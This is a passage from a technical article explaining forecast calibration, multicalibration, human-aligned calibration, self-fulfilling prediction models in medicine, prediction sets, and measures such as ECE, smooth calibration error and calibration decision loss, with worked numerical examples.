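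1. Replace the rule's various actions with two numbers, its average action over the cases in which the event happens and its average action over the cases in which it does not. By convexity, this cannot increase the average loss. No real rule could act this way, because it would have to know the outcome, but the comparison only makes the benchmark harder to beat.
2. Because c is uncorrelated with the outcome, these two averages are equal. The rule therefore does no better than a single action for the whole level set.
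3. The event happens in a share v of these cases, so the best single action is the best response to v.

If the average covariance between c and the outcome is at most α rather than zero, and changing the action by one unit changes the loss by at most B, users lose at most 2αB more than they would with the best rule. Gopalan and colleagues also show that if the collection combines each group with each benchmark rule, users can have a different loss for each group, such as each age group of patients, and still do nearly as well as the best benchmark rule for that group. The error bound is larger for smaller groups.

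The proof fails for losses that are not convex, because the average of two good actions can then be a bad one. It also doesn't cover rules for acting when c exceeds some cutoff, since a lack of correlation between c and the outcome reveals little about how often the event happens above the cutoff. Gopalan and colleagues give counterexamples for both cases.

Later work found that a weaker condition is often enough. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* describes a version of the theorem (*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, 2023) that needs only calibration and multiaccuracy, and that also holds for losses that are not convex. The proof is short. Let c be a rule that assigns an action to each case, and let D(x) = U(c(x), 1) − U(c(x), 0) be the difference that the event makes to someone who follows it. Then:

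1. E[U(c(X), Y)] = E[U(c(X), 0) + D(X) · Y]
2. = E[U(c(X), 0) + D(X) · f(X)]
3. ≤ E[f(X) · U(b(f(X)), 1) + (1 − f(X)) · U(b(f(X)), 0)]
4. = E[U(b(f(X)), Y)].

Line 2 replaces the outcome with the forecast, which is valid if multiaccuracy holds for the function D. The result is the utility the rule would bring if every forecast were a true probability. Best response would then be at least as good in every case, which gives line 3. Line 4 follows from calibration, because users of a calibrated forecast can predict their own average utility.

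For a user who either protects or accepts the risk, D has only two values, so a predictor can compete with a rule if it is calibrated and its average forecast is right over the days on which the rule protects. The original forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 meet this condition for any rule based on the wind alone. The best such rule costs 800, while trusting the forecast costs 700. The forecasts fail the condition for the rule that protects only when the forecast is 0.6 and the wind is from the west, because it rained on 80% of those days. This rule costs 650. A predictor needs multicalibration to compete with rules that combine the forecast with the group.

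When actions lie on a continuous scale, D depends on both the loss and the rule, so a fixed collection may not work for every loss. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon therefore describe calibration with multiaccuracy as sufficient for a restricted family of decision problems, and multicalibration for a larger one.

Omniprediction used to require far more data than training for a single loss. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the number of cases needed in one earlier result grew as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss. Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many cases instead of four times as many. As its title indicates, the paper's own algorithms are close to the best possible.

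### Is calibration in every group realistic?

Jessica Hullman became interested in multicalibration because she kept hearing theorists say that one could easily communicate uncertainty by using a multicalibrated model. In a second post from 2024, she contrasts this view with the medical literature, where Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of features utopian. Another medical paper she discusses describes the data requirements as too extreme, but still recommends looking for groups in which a model is poorly calibrated.

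The two sides are partly talking about different requirements. Ten features with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so a study of 10,000 patients cannot include a patient for every combination. But if the values are equally common, a group that shares the value of one feature has about 3,300 patients, or an average of 330 in each of ten forecast ranges. Multicalibration for these groups is a reasonable goal, although it does not guarantee calibration within most combinations. The medical objection is much stronger against collections that include many small intersections of groups.

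Even when there is enough data, the correction may be unnecessary. If a model has the lowest squared error of all models up to some size, and a small correction would lower that error, the corrected model must be over the size limit. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses this observation to suggest that ordinary training should already make large networks multicalibrated for groups that much smaller networks can identify. But the theory assumes perfect training, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that it doesn't specify how much smaller those networks must be.

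Hansen and colleagues tested this by running correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on tables of data about people, such as census and loan records, and another 1,700 times on images and text. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, and they mainly measured the calibration error in the worst group. They compared the algorithms with isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts forecasts without using group information. These are some of their results, with the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in the third column.

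| Model and data | Uncorrected | Multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

The algorithm produced no statistically significant improvement for neural networks on tabular data. It greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to be badly calibrated, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same gain. On images and text, the algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, sometimes by half or more.

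The correction also uses data that could have trained the model. On a set of mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues found that the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the data went to the correction, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower than at 10%, where it was highest. This is consistent with the proof that each correction lowers the squared error, because the proof compares a predictor with its corrected version, while Hansen and colleagues compare the corrected version with a model trained on all the data.

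Researchers at Meta have since reported better results. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies rarely used multicalibration because they had to list the groups by hand, the algorithms were slow, and the corrections could make a model worse. Their method needs only a list of features. In each round, it trains a set of decision trees to correct the forecasts, with the current forecast as one of the inputs, so the trees can find slices by themselves. It stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

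They tested the method on 11 datasets with logistic regression as the starting model, and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this measure.

| Method | Groups chosen in advance | Large set of other groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Small decision trees that use the listed groups | 51% | 12% |
| Original algorithm | 36% | 1% |
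| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The method in the second row comes from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025). It did nearly as well as MCGrad on the groups in its list but much worse on others, as expected, since its guarantee covers only listed groups. Dataset size also seems to matter. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset with 3.2 million people, but by only 3% and 4% on the two smallest, which had about 11,000 and 30,000. This may explain much of why these results differ from those of Hansen and colleagues, whose largest table had 200,000 people.

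Meta also compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, another older method that adjusts only the forecast, in live tests of 27 models, and MCGrad did significantly better in 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, MCGrad improved a standard measure of forecast error for 88.7% and the ECE for 86%. The ECE rose by more than 7% for about a tenth of the models, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. Some of the benefit is probably just better prediction, because MCGrad's trees can use the features to separate cases that the original model ranked together, while Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order.

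In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon identified what the trees must be able to do for this approach to work. If they can shift the forecasts of a whole group, the result is multiaccurate. If they can also shift only the group's forecasts that fall within a given range, the result is multicalibrated once the final forecasts are rounded. Older algorithms round the forecasts at every correction step, which makes them sensitive to how coarse the rounding is. The new analysis removes this sensitivity, but the approach still needs a lot of data.

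Correction seems to help most when the original model is poorly calibrated within groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies models whose training data contain only indirect or incomplete information about the outcomes. These models were less well calibrated within groups than models trained on complete data, and the correction improved them more, even though it used the same kind of information.

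## When users know more, stakes vary or forecasts change outcomes

All four premises behind the optimality theorem may fail when a doctor consults a risk model. The doctor has information from examining the patient, some patients have more to lose than others, treatment changes the risk, and a court may ask about one patient rather than the average.

### Users with judgment of their own

Multicalibration accounts for a user's extra information if the forecaster's collection includes the groups that the user can recognise. But a doctor's impression of a patient is usually not in the data, so the doctor has to combine it with the forecast. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study how well users can do this. In their model, the user first forms a level of confidence that the event will happen, such as low, medium or high.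 The user then sees a classifier's forecast and decides whether to act. Acting is better than not acting if the event happens and worse if it does not.

They call a decision rule monotone if higher confidence from either source never makes the user less likely to act. A doctor who treats a patient when both numbers are 70% should also treat when both are 80%. They argue that any rational user will follow a monotone rule.

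They prove that every monotone rule can be worse than the best rule, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the event is more common at higher levels of the user's confidence. The smallest example in their proof has three forecasts and three confidence levels. Here it is with numbers filled in for 600 patients, some of whom have a disease.

| Doctor's confidence | Forecast 0.4 | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 0.8 |
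|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 sick | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 of 100 sick | 80 of 100 sick | no patients |
| High | 80 of 100 sick | 20 of 100 sick | 80 of 100 sick |

The forecasts are calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients with a forecast of 0.4 are sick. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 20% of patients are sick when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

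Suppose the doctor wants to test the sick patients and spare the healthy ones, and both mistakes are equally bad. The best rule is to test in the three cells where 80 of 100 patients are sick, which is right for 480 patients. But at a forecast of 0.5, this rule tests patients if the doctor's confidence is medium and not if it is high. A monotone rule can't do that, so it makes the wrong choice in at least one cell, and the best monotone rule is right for 420 patients. Using only the forecast, or only the doctor's confidence, is right for 360. Combining the two in a monotone way therefore achieves only half of the possible gain.

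A doctor who had this table would have good reason to break monotonicity, so calling that irrational seems too strong. In practice, doctors don't have the table, and one who treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act is unlikely to discover that the pattern reverses for some combinations.

The problem arises because calibration averages over the doctor's levels of confidence. The forecast of 0.5 is right on average for the medium and high patients combined, but much too low for the medium patients and much too high for the high ones. A better classifier may not help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the same problem can occur even when the forecast is the true probability given all the classifier's inputs, because the doctor's confidence may depend on other information.

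They propose a condition called human alignment. Let b and b′ be forecasts with b ≤ b′, and let h and h′ be levels of the user's confidence with h ≤ h′. The forecasts are aligned if, for all such pairs,

P(event | b, h) ≤ P(event | b′, h′).

In the table, this condition fails between medium and high confidence at a forecast of 0.5. If it always holds, some monotone rule is best. If it fails by at most α (their definition also lets us set aside a small share of cases), some monotone rule is nearly best. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, that rule loses at most 2.5α right decisions per case, or 5 in 100 cases when α is 0.02.

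Calibrating the forecasts separately within each level of the user's confidence achieves alignment. The probability of the event given b and h is then b, whatever h is, so the inequality reduces to b ≤ b′. In the example, every forecast becomes 0.2 or 0.8, and a doctor who trusts the forecasts makes the right choice for 480 patients. The doctor no longer needs to weigh the forecast against their own confidence, because the forecast already reflects it.

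This requires giving the classifier the user's confidence before it produces a forecast, and having outcome data for each confidence level. Each case belongs to only one level, so the developer can recalibrate each level separately with an ordinary method and avoid the difficulties of overlapping groups. Alignment only requires the probabilities to be in the right order, a weaker condition than calibration within each level, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect methods aimed directly at alignment to need less data.

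### Experiments with human confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on an existing dataset of predictions that people made with advice from a classifier. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States on four tasks: dating a painting, detecting sarcasm, recognising a city in a picture, and guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. People stated their confidence before and after they saw the forecast. On average, the higher the forecast, the more they raised their confidence, as we would expect if they followed monotone rules.

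To measure alignment, the researchers grouped the cases into cells by three levels of human confidence and eight ranges of forecasts. The city task had only one pair of cells in the wrong order, and the other three tasks had more. The largest reversal in the income task was 0.298. The researchers then scored people and classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random case in which the event happened receives a higher number than a random case in which it didn't. Advice improved people's AUC in all four tasks, but people with advice beat the classifier alone only in the city task.

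This fits the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence because the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment. Worse alignment also didn't always mean a larger shortfall. In the income task, which had the worst alignment, people with advice scored 79.9% and the classifier scored 80.0%. In the painting task, where alignment was much better, people with advice scored 82.0% and the classifier scored 86.7%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether better alignment would improve decisions within a single task.

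Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later ran an experiment with 703 participants, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picked one card at random from the whole pile. They guessed its colour and stated their confidence, then saw an AI forecast and could change their guess. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12.

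The forecasts were calibrated by design. For each forecast value there were two piles, one with a larger share of red cards than the forecast and one with a share smaller by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In one group, the game tended to show black cards if the pile was redder than the forecast, and red cards if it was less red. This pulled the cards on display towards the forecast, so people's impressions misled them when they could otherwise have corrected the forecast. A second group saw cards biased the other way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the first, but with forecasts the researchers had recalibrated within levels of confidence, using data from 302 other participants.

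| Cards on display | Average alignment error | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the forecast | 0.00065 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the forecast | 0.00693 | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the forecast, recalibrated | 0.00236 | 0.12 |

The main measure was how often people's final guess was the best one, the more common colour in the pile. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the two well-aligned groups ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly aligned group. But the badly aligned group had also seen more misleading cards. Comparing only people with wrong first guesses removes some of that imbalance, but probably not all of it.

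The last two groups in the table are easier to compare because both saw cards with the same bias. Recalibration increased the share of right final guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether people started with the right colour or the wrong one. The odds that the improvement was real were more than 100 to 1 for people who started with the right colour, but only 2.59 to 1 for those who started with the wrong one. Calibrating within levels of confidence therefore seems to help a little, at least when it removes only part of the misalignment.

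*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered study from November 2026, examines what people learn from a classifier's forecasts. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the output of a classifier that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 cells without help.

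The researchers showed the classifier's output to three groups of 100 people. The first saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate classifier. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, most of which were below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label, "blast" or "non-blast". The table compares people's average squared calibration error, the first term in Murphy's decomposition, before and after they saw the output.

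| Classifier output | Its own calibration error | People's error before | People's error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | essentially unchanged |
| Categories only | not applicable | 0.067 | essentially unchanged |

Only the miscalibrated forecasts made people better calibrated. The novices were right about 70% of the time at first, yet almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious classifier showed them confidence levels closer to what their own accuracy justified. The novices' calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, still well below the ideal of 1.

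People who saw the cautious forecasts seem mostly to have made all their estimates less extreme, rather than learning which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. In an exploratory analysis that recalibrated everyone's estimates and compared them in Blackwell's ordering, the gain in information was tiny and much the same in each group.

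This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which covers decisions people make while they can see the forecast. The study measured people's own judgments after the classifier was removed, in one session on one task. The paper also cites earlier work in which people made better decisions with AI help when the forecasts were too extreme, because people trusted those forecasts more. Developers may therefore need to distort forecasts in one direction to teach people and in the opposite direction to help them decide. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any distortion.

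### Stakes that differ between cases

Suppose someone organises 100 outdoor events, and the forecast is a 50% chance of rain for each. Half of them are small markets that lose 1 if it rains, and the other half are concerts that lose 10. It never rains on the markets and always rains on the concerts, perhaps because the concerts are in the wet season and the forecaster ignores the season. The forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on 50 of the 100 days. From the forecasts, the organiser expects to lose

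50 × 0.5 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 × 10 = 275.

The actual loss is 50 × 10 = 500.

The organiser can also make the wrong decisions. If a tent costs 60% of what rain would cost an event, the threshold for renting one is 0.6 for every event, so an organiser who trusts the forecasts never rents. Renting a tent for each concert would have cost 300, 200 less than the losses from rain.

The theorem doesn't apply here because the utility depends on the type of event as well as on the action and the outcome. The estimate is wrong because the stakes are correlated with the forecast errors, which are all −0.5 for markets and +0.5 for concerts. Different stakes alone would not make it wrong. If the concerts and the markets had each had 25 wet days, the loss would have been exactly 275.

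Höltgen proposes calibration on sets of equal utility. Across all cases in which the user would get some utility u if the event happened, the forecasts must add up to the number of times it did happen. The same must hold across all cases in which the user would get u if the event did not happen, and both conditions must hold for every value of u. The organiser's forecasts fail because they add up to 25 for the 50 concerts, and it rained on all 50.

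If the condition holds, the forecasts predict the user's total utility exactly. We can group the cases by the utility that each outcome would bring. The total is then the sum of each utility multiplied by the number of times the user received it. Under the condition, the forecasts predict each of these counts correctly, so they also predict the total. Höltgen also shows that small differences in stakes don't matter much. If we group utilities that differ by at most δ, the prediction is off by at most δ per case on average.

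The sets depend on what the user does, because renting a tent changes what the organiser loses in the rain. To compare two rules, we therefore need the condition to hold for both. The rule with the higher predicted total is then the better one. We can't require this condition for every possible rule, because only forecasts of 0 and 1 that are always correct would meet it, so users have to limit the comparison to a few reasonable rules.

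A public forecaster usually doesn't know each user's stakes, so it can't check calibration on these sets. But it can group cases by features that often affect the stakes, such as the season, and calibrate its forecasts within each group. An organiser with enough past records could do the same for concerts and markets. The optimality theorem then applies to each type of event separately, because all cases within a type have the same stakes.

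### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts that guide medical treatment can change the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat those likely to live longest. It uses a model, trained on records from when it treated everyone, that predicts from the tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months.

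Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, so patients who have them get the lower forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and has no effect on survival for patients with slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Forecast of survival | Survivors if the centre treats everyone | Survivors if it follows the model |
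|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |

The model was perfectly calibrated on the old records, yet 20 more patients die. The usual expected utility formula uses one survival probability for both actions, but the model's forecasts are correct only for patients who receive radiotherapy.

The centre might not notice the harm if it checks only the AUC, which measures how well the model separates survivors from other patients. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the patients with low forecasts now do worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove that the AUC cannot fall when a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one starts treating only patients with good forecasts, provided the treatment harms nobody. This holds however well or badly the model performed on the old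 data. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. They give small cell lung cancer as a real case in which doctors use prognostic scores to avoid treating patients with poor prospects.

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the highest-risk patients. If a drug prevents many heart attacks among patients with high forecasts, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it, even though the AUC fell because the forecasts helped doctors prevent heart attacks.

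A calibration check would detect a change in both examples. At the cancer centre, only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. A successful heart drug would also make the old forecasts wrong, so a failed check alone is not a reason to withdraw a model. We also need to know whether patients did better or worse than forecast, and even then something else that changed at the same time may be the cause.

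Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about models that pass the check both before and after a hospital starts using them. They consider two groups of patients with different forecasts, and assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and that the groups stay the same size. If the model is calibrated at both times, each group's outcome rate equals the same forecast at both times, so it has not changed. The change in a group's rate is

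(change in treatment) × (effect of treatment),

so one of the two factors must be zero. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. For models with many features, the same reasoning shows that the change in treatment had no average effect on any level set, although it may have helped some patients and harmed others with the same forecast.

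They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is right if only the predicted outcome matters, but treatments also have costs and side effects. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would still be calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

Retraining the model on data from after the cancer centre changes its policy doesn't solve the problem. The new model would forecast 0.6 for slow-growing tumours and 0.2 for fast-growing ones. These forecasts are calibrated as long as the centre keeps the policy, and they seem to support it even more strongly than the old ones did.

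For a decision like this, the centre needs two forecasts per patient, one with treatment and one without. These would be 0.4 and 0.2 for fast-growing tumours and 0.6 and 0.6 for slow-growing ones, which shows that only the first group benefits. Estimating them requires large randomised trials or records of everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post about calibration describes a randomised trial in which a sepsis warning system reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 but reduced deaths only very slightly. The model was reasonably well calibrated, but nobody could have predicted from its calibration how much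 it would help.

### Answering for a single decision

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. As Hullman pointed out, this makes it little help to a doctor accused of negligence in a single case. Another calibrated model might have given the same patient a very different forecast, and the doctor can't tell from the forecast how much of the available information the model used.

Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data about women with the same genetic mutation. In his view, she could reasonably treat it as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on how her doctors chose to classify her. Different doctors might have used other categories and reached another number.

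He suggests we should judge the rule behind a decision, not the decision alone. If a doctor followed a rule that works well for patients with the same forecast, a bad outcome in one case is not evidence of a mistake. This seems a good defence for someone who had only the forecast, but it is much weaker for a doctor who had examined the patient and noticed something the model didn't take into account, which is the situation Hullman has in mind.

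A doctor with hundreds of patients will also see results close to the average, but a single patient may not. Höltgen thinks we can't assume calibration on a handful of very serious decisions. A good past record still gives some reason to rely on the next forecast, but he suggests it may be sensible to be more cautious than in low-stakes everyday decisions.

### Prediction sets for cautious users

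Simeone considers cautious users who rank actions by value-at-risk, the utility that an action reaches with at least a fixed probability, such as 95%. Instead of a full forecast, these users can use a prediction set that contains the real outcome with that probability.

Suppose a town has to choose a flood barrier, and there is a 95% probability that the river will peak between 2 and 3 metres. For each barrier, the town finds the worst result for any peak in this range, then chooses the barrier whose worst result is best. The actual result will be no worse than that with a probability of at least 95%. Many sets of possible peaks have a 95% probability, and a badly chosen one can make the town too pessimistic, but with the best one the town loses nothing by deciding this way.

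For rain, the set can contain "rain", "no rain" or both. At the 95% level, a user can rule out rain only if its probability is at most 5%. Above that, the worst case without protection is the full loss L, so the user protects if protection costs less than L. The threshold is therefore 0.05 whatever the user's cost-loss ratio.

The value-at-risk rule isn't always more cautious than maximising expected utility. If protection costs 1 and the loss is 100, someone who maximises expected utility protects at any probability above 0.01. At a probability of 0.04, someone using the value-at-risk rule at the 95% level doesn't protect, because the rule doesn't account for how bad the worst 5% of results are. They would need a level of 99% to be as careful. Höltgen mentions an even stricter goal, making the worst result as good as possible. A user with calibrated forecasts would then protect whenever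 the forecast is above zero.

Calibrated forecasts are useful to these users too. If the forecast is 0.2, they know that going without protection fails on 20% of such days, and they can apply whichever rule they prefer. But prediction sets can come with a guarantee even when nobody has a calibrated forecast. A method called conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past cases to decide how large the sets must be. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but it requires the new cases to resemble the old ones.

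Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee usually holds only on average over all cases. If a fifth of the cases are hard, prediction sets that contain the outcome in every easy case and in 75% of the hard ones have 95% coverage overall. A doctor responsible for a hard case has much the same problem as with a calibrated forecast, because the doctor can infer little about that patient from the average. A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but conformal prediction does not provide one.

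For cautious users, Höltgen also suggests replacing each forecast with an interval. The intervals are calibrated if the number of events is between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Suppose the interval is 0.2 to 0.4 on each of 100 days, protection costs 0.7 a day and each day of unprotected rain costs 2. If the intervals are calibrated, it will rain on 20 to 40 days, so going without protection will cost between 40 and 80 in total, while protection will cost 70. Someone who uses the middle of the interval expects to lose 60 without protection and so goes without it, but someone who wants to limit the worst total pays 70 to avoid a possible loss of 80.

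On this view, risk aversion is a response to doubt about calibration. If users knew that their forecasts would be exactly calibrated over all the cases they cared about, they would know their total utility in advance and have no reason to be cautious. Intervals let users express how much they doubt that their forecasts are calibrated. But very wide intervals don't help, because an interval from 0 to 1 is always calibrated and gives the user no information about the weather.

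## Approximate calibration and how much it can cost a decision maker

Real forecasts are never exactly calibrated, so users need to know how much a small departure from calibration can cost them. This depends on how we measure the departure. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between a forecast and the frequency of the event on its level set:

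ECE = Σ P(v) · |q(v) − v|.

P(v) is again the share of cases with forecast v, and q(v) is the fraction of those cases in which the event happens. The overconfident predictor from the thousand-day example is off by 0.1 at both of its forecasts, so its ECE is 0.1.

### Two faults of the ECE

Suppose it rains on half of all days and a predictor says 50% every day. It is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead says 49.99% before each dry day and 50.01% before each wet day, the ECE jumps to almost one half, because it never rains after the lower forecast and always rains after the higher one. Yet each forecast changed by only 0.01 percentage points. The jump is partly reasonable, since the new forecasts reveal the weather perfectly to anyone who notices the pattern. But rounding them to whole percentages brings the ECE back to 0, so the ECE can depend on digits that no user reads.

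We also can't infer much from the ECE about what a particular user loses. Hu and Wu's predictor, which predicts 0.4 and 0.6 when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, has an ECE of 0.2. But as we saw, someone who carries an umbrella when the prediction is above 0.5 loses nothing by relying on it.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example of the opposite problem. The forecast is a 50.01% chance of rain before every dry day and 49.99% before every wet day. Every forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated 50%, yet the same user now carries the umbrella on all the dry days and leaves it at home on all the wet ones. The ECE is 0.5001, nearly the same as the 0.4999 for the forecasts that were on the right side of 50%, even though those forecasts led the user to the right choice every day.

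### Measures that ignore tiny changes

Several newer measures avoid the sudden jump. One of them, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated. For the reversed forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, it is at most 0.0001, because we could change them all to 50%.

The smooth calibration error is easier to calculate. It is the largest value of

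E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]

over all functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the forecast does. This is the average profit of the gambler from the section on the definition, who buys w(v) tickets at a price of v. If the gambler may buy or sell up to one ticket per case and has no other limits, the best possible profit is the ECE. The extra rule stops the gambler from treating similar forecasts very differently. With the reversed forecasts, the numbers of tickets at 50.01% and 49.99% can differ by at most 0.0002, and the profit is at most about 0.00005. The smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration (strictly, a version of it that depends only on forecasts and outcomes) are always within a factor of two of each other, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, prove again by a simpler route.

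Small values of these measures do not protect someone who acts on a threshold. The measures treat 49.99% and 50.01% as almost the same forecast, but the two forecasts lead the umbrella user to opposite actions.

Hartline and colleagues repair this by adding random noise to each forecast before anyone acts on it. The probability of carrying the umbrella then rises gradually as the forecast passes 50%, so similar forecasts lead to similar behaviour. Gopalan and colleagues use noise spread evenly between −σ and σ. They prove that no reinterpretation of the noisy forecasts can gain more than a constant times

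σ + (smooth calibration error)/σ.

The first term accounts for the error of up to σ that the noise adds to the forecasts, and the second for the user's behaviour, which can still change at a rate of about 1/σ. The best σ is the square root of the smooth calibration error, which makes σ about 0.007 for the reversed forecasts. With this much noise, the umbrella user is right on 49.3% of days instead of none, and no other way of using the noisy forecasts would be right on more than 50.7%.

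Noise also destroys information. If the forecasts had been 50.01% before wet days and 49.99% before dry ones, the user would have been right every day without the noise but only about half the time with it.

The resulting guarantee is proportional to the square root of the smooth calibration error, and Hartline and colleagues show that no other adjustment of individual forecasts can do better in general. To see why, suppose a user sees a forecast of 0.49 and can either pay 0.495 for protection or go without and lose 1 if the event happens. If the forecaster is calibrated and says 0.49 every time, the user should not protect. If the forecaster says 0.49 and 0.51 equally often, and the event happens half the time after each, the user should protect. The smooth calibration error is at most 0.0001 in both situations, but any rule for responding to 0.49, even a random one, loses at least 0.0016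 more per case than the best choice in one of them.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu measure miscalibration by its effect on decisions. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest swap regret that a user who trusts the forecasts can have, across all decision tasks with utilities between 0 and 1. For other utilities, the bound scales with their range. If the best and worst results of a decision are $10,000 apart, a CDL of 0.01 means that the user's swap regret is at most $100 per decision.

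In a single task, a user may gain less by swapping actions than by choosing a new response to each forecast. Hu and Wu show that this difference doesn't affect the CDL, because the CDL is a maximum over tasks, including those with a separate action for every forecast. We can therefore calculate the CDL from the loss a user could have avoided by choosing the best response to each forecast.

Cost-loss users are enough to find the CDL up to a factor of two. Take a user who loses 1 without protection and pays t for it. Their avoidable loss from trusting the forecasts is

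loss(t) = Σ P(v) · max(q(v) − t, 0) for forecasts v up to t

+ Σ P(v) · max(t − q(v), 0) for forecasts v above t.

The first sum covers cases in which the user should have paid for protection, and the second covers cases in which they paid for it needlessly. If M is the largest value of loss(t) over all thresholds, then

M ≤ CDL ≤ 2M.

The lower bound holds because these users' utilities fit into a range of length 1. For the upper bound, let u(p) be the highest expected utility available in a given task when the event has probability p. The slope of u at p is how much more utility the best action at p gives if the event happens than if it doesn't, so it lies between −1 and 1. As p rises, the user switches to actions that do better when the event happens, so the slope can only increase, by at most 2 in total. An increase of s at a threshold t adds s · loss(t) to the user's avoidable loss,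 so the total avoidable loss is at most 2M.

When a task has three actions, the loss can exceed M. For Hu and Wu's forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, M is 0.1, because no single threshold can lead to the wrong action at both. Suppose the umbrella user can also take a bus, which has utility 0.61 in any weather. At a forecast of 0.4, going without an umbrella seems to be worth 0.6, so the user takes the bus, although going without is really worth 0.8. At 0.6, the user again takes the bus, although carrying the umbrella is really worth 0.8. The user loses 0.19 each time, almost the maximum of 2M = 0.2.

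Here are the measures for the three predictors discussed so far. This comparison leaves out the bus, and the umbrella user gets utility 1 when their choice matches the weather and 0 otherwise.

| Forecasts | ECE | Smooth calibration error | Umbrella user's avoidable loss | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6, true frequencies 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 49.99% before dry days, 50.01% before wet days | 0.4999 | 0.00005 | 0 | about 0.5 |
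| 50.01% before dry days, 49.99% before wet days | 0.5001 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1 |

Even the second predictor has a high CDL, because a user with a threshold of 0.51 would never protect against rain, even though it is certain to rain on half the days.

### How the CDL relates to the ECE

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

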